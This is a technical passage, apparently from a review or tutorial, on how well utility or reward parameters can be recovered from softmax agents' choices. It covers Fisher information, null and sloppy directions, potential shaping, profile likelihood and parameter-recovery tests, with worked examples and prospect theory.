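The quantities Q_φ and V_φ satisfy the same equations, so ∇Q = Q_φ and ∇V = V_φ. In other words, a small rise in the weight on a feature raises the value of an action in proportion to how much of that feature the agent expects to collect after taking it. Since log π = β(Q − V), the gradient of the log-probability of an action is

∇ log π(a | s) = β [Q_φ(s, a) − V_φ(s)] = β A_φ(s, a).

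A_φ is the feature advantage, which measures how much more of each feature the action brings than the policy does on average from the same state. The known dynamics don't depend on θ, so they add nothing to the gradient. For a whole record, the Fisher information is therefore

I(θ) = β² E[(Σ_t A_φ(s_t, a_t))(Σ_t A_φ(s_t, a_t))ᵀ] = β² Σ_t E[A_φ(s_t, a_t) A_φ(s_t, a_t)ᵀ].

The second equality holds because the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy, so the products of advantages from different moves also average to zero. If the agent makes only one move, A_φ is φ − φ̄, and the formula becomes the one for one-off choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this result for agents with a fixed number of moves and no discounting, including agents with infinitely many states and actions.

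In the two-state example, the agent can stay or switch in states A and B, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the observer knows that staying in A earns nothing, and wants to find the rewards for entering B, staying in B and leaving B. At θ = 0 and β = 1, the agent moves at random. Switching from A instead of staying raises its expected feature totals by (0.55, 0.45, 0.45). The first number is below 1 because an agent that stays in A may still enter B later. Staying in B instead of leaving changes the expected feature totals by (−0.45, 1.45, −0.55).

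These two vectors play the same role as the feature differences in the traveller example. One choice in each state gives a matrix with eigenvalues of about 0.66, 0.17 and 0. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is (9, −1, −10), which adds 9 to the reward for entering B, subtracts 1 from the reward for staying there and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving. This change is potential shaping with ψ(A) = 0 and ψ(B) = 10, and it can be found from the matrix without knowing about potential shaping beforehand.

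When there is no discounting and the environment has no randomness, the summed advantage of a record is its feature total minus the expected total. The Fisher information is then β² times the covariance matrix of the feature totals, which an analyst can estimate by simulating the agent many times. With random dynamics, this shortcut overstates the information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split the covariance into a part due to the agent's actions and a part due to chance, and only the first belongs in the Fisher information. For example, if fog delays a commuter's train, the time spent waiting varies from day to day, but an analyst can't infer from that variation how much the commuter minds waiting.

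### From the matrix to a set of estimates

Vollert, Drovandi and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic model reduction by analysing model sloppiness*, set out a procedure of this kind for a model of coral growth. Adapted to utility parameters, it has these steps:

1. Fit θ by maximum likelihood and check that the search has reached a peak.
2. Compute the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood at the fitted θ, or the Fisher information.
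3. Find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
4. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and divide them all by the largest.
5. Read each eigenvector as a combination of parameters. Dividing its entries by the largest one makes it easier to read.
6. Choose a cut-off and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above it.
7. Report estimates only for combinations inside the subspace that these eigenvectors span.

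The cut-off is necessary because rounding errors typically give a null direction an eigenvalue around 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest, rather than exactly zero. A cut-off slightly above that level removes only the exact ambiguities. A higher one also removes parameter combinations with small but non-zero eigenvalues, which more data could determine, so researchers who use one should say so.

Even if the individual weights remain unknown, an observer can precisely determine any weighted sum c·θ for which c lies in the retained subspace, at right angles to every null direction. From the traveller's record, an observer can predict how often they would choose an option that saves three units of time and three of money, but not whether they would give up two units of money to save one of time. For the commuter with a £2 toll, the record covers trades of 20 minutes for £2, and therefore 10 minutes for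 £1, but not the bypass that saves 10 minutes for £1.60.

Projecting the fitted θ onto the identifiable subspace can produce weights that are misleading to report individually. The commuter's choices at a £2 toll fix only one combination of the two weights, and the projected weights are a loss of about 0.05 per minute and a *gain* of 0.005 per pound. Together they reproduce the commuter's behaviour exactly, but the second weight on its own implies that this person enjoys paying tolls. The choices support only the value of the combination, because the separate weights depend on having set the undetermined part of θ to zero.

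Projection is useful during fitting. When outcomes are random, methods that compare the agent's average feature totals with the model's can give wrong estimates, because chance variation in a finite record may shift the observed averages along a null direction. There is no curvature in that direction, so the estimate drifts. To prevent this, Villin and colleagues project the parameters and the observed averages onto the identifiable subspace. In a deterministic environment, the projection does not change their loss function.

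Statistical software often handles null directions without reporting them as such. The package by Hasan and colleagues finds data columns that are combinations of other columns and deletes some of them. If it deleted the traveller's money column, the coefficient labelled as the time weight would actually estimate a combination of the time and money weights.

In the manual for the statistics package Stata, *Intro 6 — Identification* warns that checking whether the Hessian has full rank does not show which parameters cause a failure. Its example is a small inflation model in which two parameters, kappa and gamma, affect the data only through their product. After the user fixes gamma at 1, Stata estimates kappa at 0.17 with a standard error of 0.05. Fixing gamma at 2 would have halved both numbers, so the small standard error measures precision only relative to an arbitrary choice of gamma.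 An eigenvector of the Hessian with a zero eigenvalue would have shown the trade-off between kappa and gamma.

### Why one calculation covers every θ

For linear rewards and a known, fixed β, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two parameter vectors give the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian, and that this kernel is the same at every θ. So if the log-likelihood has no flat direction at the fitted θ, no distant θ fits equally well, even though a Hessian describes the log-likelihood only near one point.

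The proof starts from the curvature in a direction ξ, which by the formula for the Fisher information is

ξᵀ I(θ) ξ = β² Σ_t E[(ξ·A_φ(s_t, a_t))²].

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. So ξ is in the kernel only if the reward change ξ·φ gives no action an advantage over any other in any state the agent reaches. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the only such changes are potential shaping and changes to rewards for things that never happen. Neither kind of change depends on the agent's current weights θ, because a softmax agent gives every action some probability whatever θ is, so it can always reach the same states.

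An observer can therefore look for null directions at whichever θ is most convenient. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, so there is no forward problem to solve. Counting zero eigenvalues is also safer there than at large weights. If the traveller's weights on time and money were both 10, the non-zero eigenvalue would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which the observer could mistake for a rounding error. But the eigenvalues at θ = 0 don't show how precise the estimates will be, because that depends on how the agent really behaves.

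Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how quickly estimates improve. They measure the error in the Hessian norm, (θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ), to which an error contributes only to the extent that it affects behaviour. For the traveller at θ = 0, this is 1.25 times the squared error in the sum of the time and money weights, so an estimate that was wrong by 5 on time, −5 on money and 100 on comfort would have an error of zero.

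Measured this way, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. Unlike earlier guarantees for recovering the parameters, this one does not require the agent to visit every state often enough. It requires the Hessian to have no zero eigenvalues, but when some are zero, the same argument works within the identifiable subspace.

When the environment is deterministic and the agent really is a softmax agent with a linear reward, no method's error can shrink faster than 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. If the error is measured with the Fisher information of a single trajectory, the limit is a constant times d/n, where d is the number of parameters. This limit holds even if the observer already knows θ to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood.

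With random dynamics, the upper and lower bounds can differ. Chance variation in the feature totals adds to the error of the method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse. Maximum likelihood might avoid this, but the shape of its log-likelihood can then make the best fit hard to find. It is not known whether any practical method achieves the best possible rate in such environments.

### Rothenberg's local result

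The link between curvature and identifiability is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. Rothenberg (1971) showed in *Identification in Parametric Models* that, under weak regularity conditions, the parameters of any statistical model with a finite number of them are locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Parameters are locally identifiable if no other values near the true ones give the same distribution of data.

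One of the conditions is that the number of non-zero eigenvalues stays the same throughout some neighbourhood of the true values. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a note with the same main title as Rothenberg's paper, gives an example where this fails. Suppose the data are normally distributed with variance 1 and mean θ². The Fisher information is 4θ², which is zero at θ = 0 and positive at all nearby values, so the condition fails at θ = 0. Yet θ is identifiable there, because no other value gives a mean of zero. At θ = 1 the information is positive and no nearby value gives the same distribution, but the distant value −1 does.

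The same thing can happen in a utility model if an analyst writes a weight as w² to keep it nonnegative. The Hessian then has a zero eigenvalue at w = 0, even if the record contains enough data to show that the agent does not care about the feature.

Rothenberg also gave conditions for global identification, summarised in *Rothenberg (1971)*, a set of notes on his paper. They cover models whose log-likelihood is linear in the parameters except for one term that does not depend on the data. One-off softmax choices with linear utility have this form once the menus are given, and so do undiscounted sequential choices in a deterministic environment. Sequential choices under random dynamics do not, because the agent responds to the outcomes it expects, while the record contains only the outcomes that occurred. For softmax agents with linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result is stronger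 than Rothenberg's because it covers random dynamics and describes any null directions.

### Units and parameterisation

The size of an eigenvalue depends on the units of the features. Suppose the observer watches the commuter for one day with a £2 toll and one day with a £4 toll, so that both weights are identifiable. With time in minutes, the eigenvalues are about 183 and 0.43, and the eigenvector of the larger one lies almost entirely along the weight on time. With the same data but time in hours, the eigenvalues are about 4.8 and 0.0045, and the eigenvector of the larger one lies almost entirely along the weight on money. This happens because a step of length 1 along the time axis is one unit of utility per minute in the first case and one unit per hour in the second, which is a sixty times smaller change.

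The choice of units also changes the projected estimates. With the £2 toll alone and time in hours, the projected weights imply a gain of 0.49 per pound paid, about a hundred times the figure with time in minutes. Neither the number of zero eigenvalues nor the list of questions the observer can answer depends on the units. However, readers cannot interpret a claim that behaviour determines "mostly the weight on time" without knowing how the researcher scaled the features.

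Vollert and colleagues deal with units by taking logarithms of the parameters, so that a step is a proportional change. Each eigenvector then describes a product of powers of the parameters instead of a sum. Logarithms suit the coral model, whose parameters are all positive, but a utility weight may be negative or zero. Taking logarithms also makes a linear model nonlinear, so its null directions depend on the parameter values. The traveller's null change raises the weight on time and lowers the weight on money by the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, its direction is (1, −1) if both weights are 1, but (4, −1) if the weight on time is 1 and the weight on money is 4. Dividing each feature by its typical spread across the menus avoids these problems, but the results then depend on which menus the agent faced.

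### Nonlinear utilities and unfinished fits

When utility is not linear in its parameters, the kernel can change with the true parameter values. Suppose a person gets utility w·m^ρ from m pounds, where w is the importance of money and ρ describes how quickly extra pounds lose their appeal. Choices between enough different amounts can determine both parameters if w is positive, but if w is 0, changing ρ has no effect on the person's choices, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue that it lacks elsewhere. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models and the Rank of the Fisher* (2026) studies a similar problem in models that use several abilities to explain test answers. If the model allows for two abilities but only one affects the answers, the information matrix at the true values may have a lower rank than it has elsewhere.

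An unknown β also makes the model nonlinear, because behaviour depends on β times θ. With a single weight of 1 and β = 1, the null direction raises the weight and lowers β by the same small amount. But moving along it to a weight of 1.5 and β = 0.5 changes the product to 0.75, so the agent behaves differently. The parameters that produce the same behaviour form a curve, and the eigenvector gives only the curve's direction at one point. Stata's manual notes that parameters can also seem unidentifiable at a simple starting value but be identifiable at practically any value nearby, and it recommends trying other starting values.

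Nonlinear utilities also make it risky to compute the Hessian before the fit is complete. For a single choice of option i with utilities u_j(θ), differentiating twice gives

−∇² log p_i = β² Cov(∇u) − β (∇²u_i − Σ_j p_j ∇²u_j).

The covariance term is the Fisher information in the choice. The other term depends on which option the agent chose. With linear utilities, this term is always zero because ∇²u = 0. Otherwise, it averages to zero only if the model's choice probabilities are correct.

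The model with mean θ² shows how misleading the extra term can be. If the data average 1, the best fits are θ = 1 and θ = −1, where the curvature per observation is 4. At θ = 0 the curvature is −2, and at θ = 0.58 it is almost exactly zero. If a search stopped at θ = 0.58, the analyst might conclude that no amount of data could determine θ. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for policy parameters instead of reward parameters. The Hessian is again proportional to the Fisher information when the optimisation is exact and the model can represent the best policy. Otherwise, they treat this relation as an approximation.

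When the dynamics are random and the record is short, the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood can have a negative eigenvalue even if the reward is linear. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an agent that makes two moves. On the first, one action leads to state y for certain, and the other leads to x or y with equal probability. On the second, the agent can take a reward of θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, or take nothing. The record contains one trajectory, in which the agent chose the random action, landed in y and took the reward. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at (θ_x, θ_y) = (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2), but 1.64 halfway between them, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue somewhere on the line joining the two points. The Fisher information has no negative eigenvalues at any point, because it averages over everything that could have happened after the random action, including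 landing in x.

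## Weakly determined directions and how much data they need

Parameters can in principle be recovered along a direction in which the log-likelihood curves only slightly, unlike along a null direction, but doing so can require an impractical number of observed choices. A model can therefore be structurally identifiable, with no zero eigenvalues, while most of its parameters remain unknown in practice.

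### The standard error along an eigenvector

Suppose an observer repeats a set of choices n times, and v is an eigenvector of the Fisher information for one set, with eigenvalue λ. At the true parameters, the slope of the log-likelihood along v is zero on average, but it varies by chance from one record to another. Its variance is nλ, because the Fisher information is also the variance of the slope. The expected curvature along v is nλ too, so if the slope at the true parameters happens to be g, the peak lies about g/(nλ) away from them. A typical g is about √(nλ), so the typical error is

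standard error = √(nλ) / (nλ) = 1/√(nλ).

Halving the error takes four times as many choices, and a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as many choices to estimate with the same precision. A better fitting method generally can't reduce these requirements, because the inverse of the Fisher information sets a lower bound on the covariance of the estimates (Browning and Simpson, 2022, *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*). The bound applies to unbiased estimates, so an observer can get below it only by using information from outside the record.

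### A nearly degenerate traveller

The earlier traveller's choices could not separate the weights on time and money, but a small change to those choices makes all three weights identifiable. Each set now contains three choices between two options, with feature differences of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). One option saves ten minutes and a pound in the first choice, saves ten minutes and 90p in the second, and is more comfortable by a tenth of a point in the third. With θ = 0 and β = 1, the Hessian for one set has the rows (0.5, 0.475, 0), (0.475, 0.4525, 0) and (0, 0, 0.0025).

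| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Standard error after 1,000 sets | Sets needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.72, 0.69, 0) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 105 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.0025 | 0.63 | 40,000 |
| (0.69, −0.72, 0) | 0.00066 | 1.23 | 152,000 |

The first eigenvector corresponds roughly to the sum of the weights on time and money, and the last to their difference. An observer could estimate the sum well in an afternoon, but would need about 42 years at ten sets a day to estimate the difference equally well.

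### Correlated weights and weights that hardly matter

Inverting the Hessian converts these results into errors for the individual weights. The covariance matrix of the estimates is approximately

C = H⁻¹/n = Σ_i v_i v_iᵀ / (nλ_i).

Each eigenvector adds to the variance of every weight that has a nonzero entry in it, and those with the smallest eigenvalues usually add the most. For the traveller, H⁻¹ has the rows (724, −760, 0), (−760, 800, 0) and (0, 0, 400). After 1,000 sets, the standard errors are therefore 0.85 for time, 0.89 for money and 0.63 for comfort.

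The correlation between two estimates is their covariance divided by the product of their standard errors. For time and money this is −760/√(724 × 800), or −0.9986. If the estimate for time is too high, the estimate for money is almost certainly too low by a similar amount. The errors nearly cancel in the sum of the two weights, which has a standard error of only 0.06.

The weight on comfort has a large error for a different reason. A tenth of a point of comfort barely affects the choice. An analyst can tell correlation from insensitivity by calculating the standard error a weight would have if all the other weights were known. This is 1/√(nH_jj), where H_jj is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. Knowing the weight on money would cut the error for time from 0.85 to 0.04, but the error for comfort would stay at 0.63 even if all the other weights were known.

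The remedies also differ. If the options in the third choice differed by a full point of comfort, 400 sets would be enough for a standard error of 0.1. That change wouldn't help estimate the difference between the time and money parameters. Adding a choice between saving ten minutes and saving a pound would reduce the number of sets needed to estimate that difference from 152,000 to 200.

Both problems can affect the same parameters. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, simulated a fermentation tank that turns glucose into ethanol. The effects of two of the model's constants largely offset each other, and only the last few ethanol readings carried information about them. Thirty sampling times concentrated towards the end of the run gave better estimates of these constants than 60 evenly spaced ones.

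In a choice model, near-certain choices can also cause insensitivity. When two options differ in utility by a large u and β = 1, the factor p(1 − p) in the Hessian is close to e^(−u). Each further unit of utility therefore multiplies the number of choices needed by about 2.7. An agent that prefers one option by 5 units picks it 99.3 per cent of the time, and the observer needs about 38 times as many choices as when the agent is indifferent, or about 5,500 times as many if the preference is 10 units.

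A very noisy agent's choices also give little information, because the Hessian contains a factor of β². For a fixed difference in utility and a known β, the product β²p(1 − p) is largest when β times the difference is about 2.4. The most informative agent therefore chooses the better option about 92 per cent of the time.

Simply lengthening an experiment may not help much. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, simulated people learning which of two options pays off more often. The 95 per cent interval for β covered, on average, two thirds of the permitted range with 100 trials and still a third with 2,000.

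### Sloppy models

The traveller's largest eigenvalue is about 1,450 times the smallest. In models with dozens of parameters, the ratio is often far larger, with the eigenvalues spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The physicists Kevin Brown and James Sethna called such models sloppy in 2003. Parameter combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

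The first broad survey came from systems biology, which models the chemistry of cells. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as circadian rhythms and metabolism, with parameter counts ranging from about ten to more than 200. All the models were sloppy, and none had a clear gap between important and unimportant combinations of parameters. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest.

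Gutenkunst and colleagues then calculated how well ideal data would determine the parameters. They assumed that each model was exactly right and that the modeller had 100 measurements per parameter, each with an error of 10 per cent. Even then, many parameters in most of the models would be uncertain by more than 100 per cent. Correlations between parameters caused much of this uncertainty, since very few parameters lined up with a single eigenvector.

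A utility model with only three parameters can have a weakly determined direction. Suppose a person chooses between staying at home and taking a walk of up to ten kilometres, and the utility of a walk is θ₁m + θ₂m² + θ₃m³, where m is its length as a fraction of ten kilometres. If the lengths on offer are spread evenly and θ = 0, the entry of the Hessian in row j and column k is 1/(4(j + k + 1)). The eigenvalues are about 0.16, 0.0047 and 0.000053. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take about 600 choices in the best-determined direction and 1.9 million in the worst-determined one. The terms m, m² and m³ rise together over this range, so raising one weight can largely make up for lowering another.

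*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) gives the same explanation for sloppiness in general. The data reflect only the combined effect of many parameters, which can compensate for one another.

### Counting the recoverable directions

If an observer needs a standard error of at most s, the recoverable directions are those with

λ ≥ 1/(ns²).

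The number of such directions is the effective dimension of the problem. For the traveller with 1,000 sets, it is one if the observer needs a standard error of 0.1, two if a standard error of 1 is enough, and three if a standard error of 2 is enough. With 200,000 sets, it is three even for a standard error of 0.1.

Suppose a model has 20 parameters and eigenvalues of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. With s = 0.1, an observer can recover one direction from 100 repetitions, three from 10,000 and five from a million. Each further direction needs ten times as much data. Repeating an experiment a billion times is impractical, so in practice the parameters seem to have only a few recoverable dimensions, even though the model has no null directions. A claim that behaviour reveals only a low-dimensional part of a utility function often rests on a spectrum like this one, so anyone who makes it should state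 the amount of data and the precision it assumes.

Many cut-offs ignore the amount of data. Chis and colleagues infer from earlier work that researchers call a model sloppy when its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of the largest. An observer who used that fraction as a cut-off would keep the traveller's weight on comfort and drop the difference between the weights on time and money, whether they had ten sets or ten million.

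*Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) uses the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues as another measure, which needs no threshold. It equals 3 for three equal eigenvalues and is close to 1 if one dominates. The traveller's score is 1.02. Because the score depends on how unevenly the information is spread and not on how much there is, it would be the same after a million sets, when the standard errors of all three weights would be below 0.03.

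Some spectra have a natural cutoff between large and small eigenvalues. Browning and Simpson calculated the eigenvalues for several models of tumour growth. In two of the models, the large eigenvalues were several powers of ten larger than the one or two smallest.

When exact and approximate ambiguities occur together, removing the exact ones may help very little. *Full-Trajectory Learning of Open Quantum Systems* (2026) reports an attempt to recover the coefficients that govern how a quantum system evolves. The learned coefficients bore little relation to the true ones, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.14 in two runs. Projecting both sets onto the 29-dimensional identifiable subspace to remove the exact ambiguities changed the correlations only to −0.28 and −0.22. The failure was due to about ten almost flat directions inside that subspace.

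### Can the parameters of a sloppy model be recovered?

Chis and colleagues objected that biologists had begun to cite sloppiness as a reason why parameters cannot have unique values. All six sloppy models they tested were at least locally structurally identifiable, and good experiments could also make some of them practically identifiable. In a simulated chain of 14 chemical reactions with 16 parameters, designed experiments reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7 per cent and the widest to 10.5 per cent, although the model was still sloppy.

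Sloppiness depends on the ratio between eigenvalues, while precision depends on their size. Repeating the same experiment a hundred times multiplies every eigenvalue by a hundred and cuts every standard error to a tenth, but leaves the ratio unchanged. Reducing sloppiness is therefore a poor goal for an experiment. For a network of six genes, Chis and colleagues compared the experiments that brought this ratio closest to one with those that made the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. The second design was much sloppier but gave narrower intervals, averaging 16.9 per cent compared with 22.8 per cent for the first.

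The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gutenkunst and colleagues accept that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would remove it, but they doubt whether such experiments are practical. For human choices, this depends on the kind of choice being studied. A researcher can freely vary the prices in a questionnaire, but can't have someone repeat their career under different conditions.

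Another objection is that the eigenvalues depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher information into any matrix with positive eigenvalues, without changing any predictions. In the example of the walks, an analyst could replace m, m² and m³ with three combinations of them that are uncorrelated over the range of lengths and equally large on average. The model would describe the same utility curves, but all three eigenvalues would be 0.25. The old weights would be as hard to estimate as before, so the change helps only if the analyst can answer their question with the new weights.

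Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016), in *The Geometry of Sloppiness*, define sloppiness by comparing two measures of distance between parameter values. One measures how easily the values could be told apart using noisy data, and the other is a reference that the modeller chooses. Anyone who reports only the eigenvalues has implicitly chosen straight-line distance in the parameters' existing units as the reference. For utility weights, a better reference might be how much an error in each weight would harm the person whose utility it is.

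Transtrum and colleagues also measure the width, in different directions, of the set of all predictions a model can make. These widths do not depend on how the model is parameterised. In sloppy models, they shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next, so the set is shaped like a ribbon, much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. This suggests that the low effective dimension of these models is not just a result of the units chosen for their parameters.

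Not every utility model is sloppy. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) note in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* that fitting a plane to data, as in ordinary regression, gives eigenvalues of similar size. A softmax model of one-off choices with linear utility is close to that case, because its Hessian is a sum of covariance matrices of the features. If the features vary independently and by similar amounts, and no choice is close to certain, the eigenvalues will be similar too. When the eigenvalues of such a model differ widely, the usual cause is the particular set of choices the agent faced.

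### Whether to discard the flat directions

A model can predict well even when its parameters are poorly known. Gutenkunst and colleagues describe a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. The 95 per cent interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions about the effect of a drug that blocked part of the system, and experiments confirmed some of them. According to Transtrum and colleagues, this requires the predictions to depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data.

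It would have been hard to match that precision by measuring each parameter separately. One of the predictions involved 24 parameters, and Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that a biologist would have to measure all of them to within 25 per cent. If even one were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless.

The same applies to asking the traveller to state each weight instead of watching their choices. Suppose the stated weights had the same standard errors as estimates from 1,000 sets of choices, 0.85 for time and 0.89 for money, but their errors were uncorrelated. The standard error of their sum would then be 1.23 instead of 0.06.

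A direction that hardly affected past choices may still strongly affect future ones. After 1,000 sets, an observer can predict the difference in utility between two options that differ by three units of both time and money with a standard error of 0.19. If the traveller instead has to give up a unit of money to save a unit of time, the standard error is 1.74. If the estimated difference is then zero, the chance that they pay ranges from 15 to 85 per cent within one standard error of the estimate. Deleting the flat direction from the model would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. Villin and colleagues show that the same problem can arise when a learned reward is used under new dynamics, because the best policy may then depend on directions about which the earlier demonstrations gave little information.

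A flat direction also does not correspond to a part that the model could do without. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) studies how the performance of biological systems depends on their physical properties. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, the eigenvalues for the connection strengths spanned about five powers of ten, so networks with very different connections could perform almost equally well. But each flat direction combined many connections, and its flatness did not mean that a smaller network would perform as well. Likewise, the traveller cares about both time and money, even if the record determines little more than the sum of the two weights.

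A possible compromise is to keep some of the original parameters instead of combinations of them. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on robots that explore to learn the physical properties of their surroundings, first finds the directions with large eigenvalues. It then selects a small set of parameters that the data determine well and that are only weakly correlated with one another. These parameters are easier to interpret than combinations, but their estimates still depend on assumptions about the parameters left out.

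White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that new experiments to estimate the flat directions can make details matter that the modeller had safely left out. The model may then fit badly and give large systematic errors. For example, if the new choices include a crowded bus, a model without a weight for crowding might attribute the traveller's reluctance to the fare.

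### Checking with the profile likelihood

All these standard errors treat the log-likelihood as a parabola around its peak. That approximation is least reliable in the flattest directions, because the quadratic term there is so small that higher-order terms determine how far the parameters can move before the fit becomes poor. In the growth-factor model, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues found that the approximation greatly overstated the uncertainty of one prediction, and they warn that it can understate the uncertainty of others.

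Villin and colleagues prove that their error bounds for softmax agents hold once the information in the least-informed identifiable direction passes a threshold. This threshold grows with the fourth power of the number of moves in a trajectory. In experiments, however, their method worked well with much less data than the theory requires.

The profile likelihood does not approximate the log-likelihood by a parabola. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others at each value, and records the best log-likelihood. The 95 per cent interval contains every value whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. *Driving the Model to Its Limit* (Maiwald, Hass and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three shapes the resulting curve can take.

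If the profile likelihood curve drops below the threshold on both sides, the parameter is identifiable. Suppose an agent with β = 1 cares about a single feature and picks the option with one more unit of it in 19 of 20 choices. The best estimate of the weight is 2.9. The Hessian gives an interval from 0.9 to 5.0, while the profile gives one from 1.4 to 5.8. The profile interval extends higher because large weights all predict nearly the same behaviour.

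The parameter is practically non-identifiable if the curve is not completely flat but fails to drop below the threshold on at least one side. This happens if the agent picks the better option all 20 times. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weight grows, and the interval runs from 2.3 to infinity. A numerical search for the peak would still stop at some finite weight. If it stopped at 10, the Hessian would give a standard error of 33 and an interval from −55 to 75. That interval includes a weight of zero, under which the agent would have about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the better option every time. More choices between options of the same kind would eventually give a finite interval, because an agent with a finite weight sometimes picks the worse option.

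A completely flat curve means that the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. The commuter who only ever faces a £2 toll is an example.

Profile intervals also answer part of the objection about units. *In silico model development and optimization of in vitro lung cell population*, which applies the method to models of growing lung cells, notes that the results do not depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. The drawback is computing time, because each point on each curve requires a new fit.

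The curves for individual parameters can also make a record seem less informative than it is. After 1,000 sets, the traveller's weights on time and money would both have wide profiles, even though the observer would know their sum to within about 0.1. To see this, the analyst has to rewrite the model with the sum as a parameter and profile the sum.

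## How well parameters are recovered in models of people and animals

Psychologists and neuroscientists fit utility models to individual people and use the estimates to compare, for example, patients with healthy volunteers. Most use simulations, rather than the eigenvalues of a Hessian, to check whether the estimates can be trusted. Recovery in these simulations ranges from nearly perfect to almost none, sometimes for different parameters of the same model.

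### The parameter recovery test

In a parameter recovery test, a researcher picks parameter values, simulates the choices an agent with those values would make in the experiment, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. Researchers usually summarize the results with the correlation r between the true and estimated values of each parameter across many simulated agents.

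*Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, for example, treats the values fitted to 43 people as the true ones, simulates choices between the same gambles, and refits the model. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* calls a correlation below 0.4 poor, 0.4 to 0.6 fair, 0.6 to 0.75 good, and anything higher excellent.

These labels can mislead because r depends on how much the true values vary. Suppose the estimates of a weight have a standard error of 0.3. If the researcher draws the true values evenly from −1 to 1, r will be about 0.89. If real people's weights have a standard deviation of only 0.25, r will be about 0.64 for them in the same experiment. The correlation also doesn't measure bias, so a method that estimated every weight at exactly half its true value would still give an r of 1.

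A separate correlation for each parameter can also hide which combinations of parameters the data determine well or badly. For example, the nearly degenerate traveller's choices determined the sum of the weights on time and money much better than their difference. If the two weights vary independently between travellers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone's errors are those already calculated for 1,000 sets of choices, a recovery test would give respectable correlations of about 0.76 and 0.75 for the two weights. The correlation would be above 0.99 for the sum but only 0.63 for the difference, and few researchers would think to calculate either.

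A recovery test cannot show whether people choose in the way the model describes, because the simulated agents follow the model by construction. Simulated agents that use simple rules of thumb, such as judging a gamble by only one feature, still produce distinctive estimates when a researcher fits them with a utility model they don't use. A reviewer of *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* makes the related point that omitting part of the true process from a model, such as a tendency for past choices to influence later ones, can bias the estimates of the remaining parameters.

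Some researchers therefore add a model recovery test. *Policy shaping*, for example, simulated choices from each of its candidate models and counted how often each candidate fitted best. This shows whether researchers can use such data to tell the candidates apart, but it doesn't help if all the candidates are wrong.

### Curvature and noise in prospect theory

Much of the evidence concerns cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed as a description of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, care less and less about each extra pound, mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, a simple version is

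v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and −L(−x)^ρ for losses

w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^η)

V = w(p) v(x)

P(first gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [V₁ − V₂])).

The exponent ρ sets the curvature of utility, as in the earlier example of money, and L is loss aversion. The exponent η controls how much probabilities are distorted. When η is 0.5, for instance, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 12 per cent and a 90 per cent chance gets a weight of 72 per cent. When L and η are both 1, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. The last line is the softmax rule.

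Curvature and noise are hard to separate because both change how strongly a difference in money affects the choice. Suppose two people choose between a 50 per cent chance of £100 and a sure £20, £30 or £40. A person with ρ = 1, η = 1 and β = 0.05 would take the gamble 82, 73 and 62 per cent of the time respectively, and a person with ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.212 would take it 87, 73 and 54 per cent of the time. The second person is more averse to risk but also more consistent, and the two behave similarly over these three choices.

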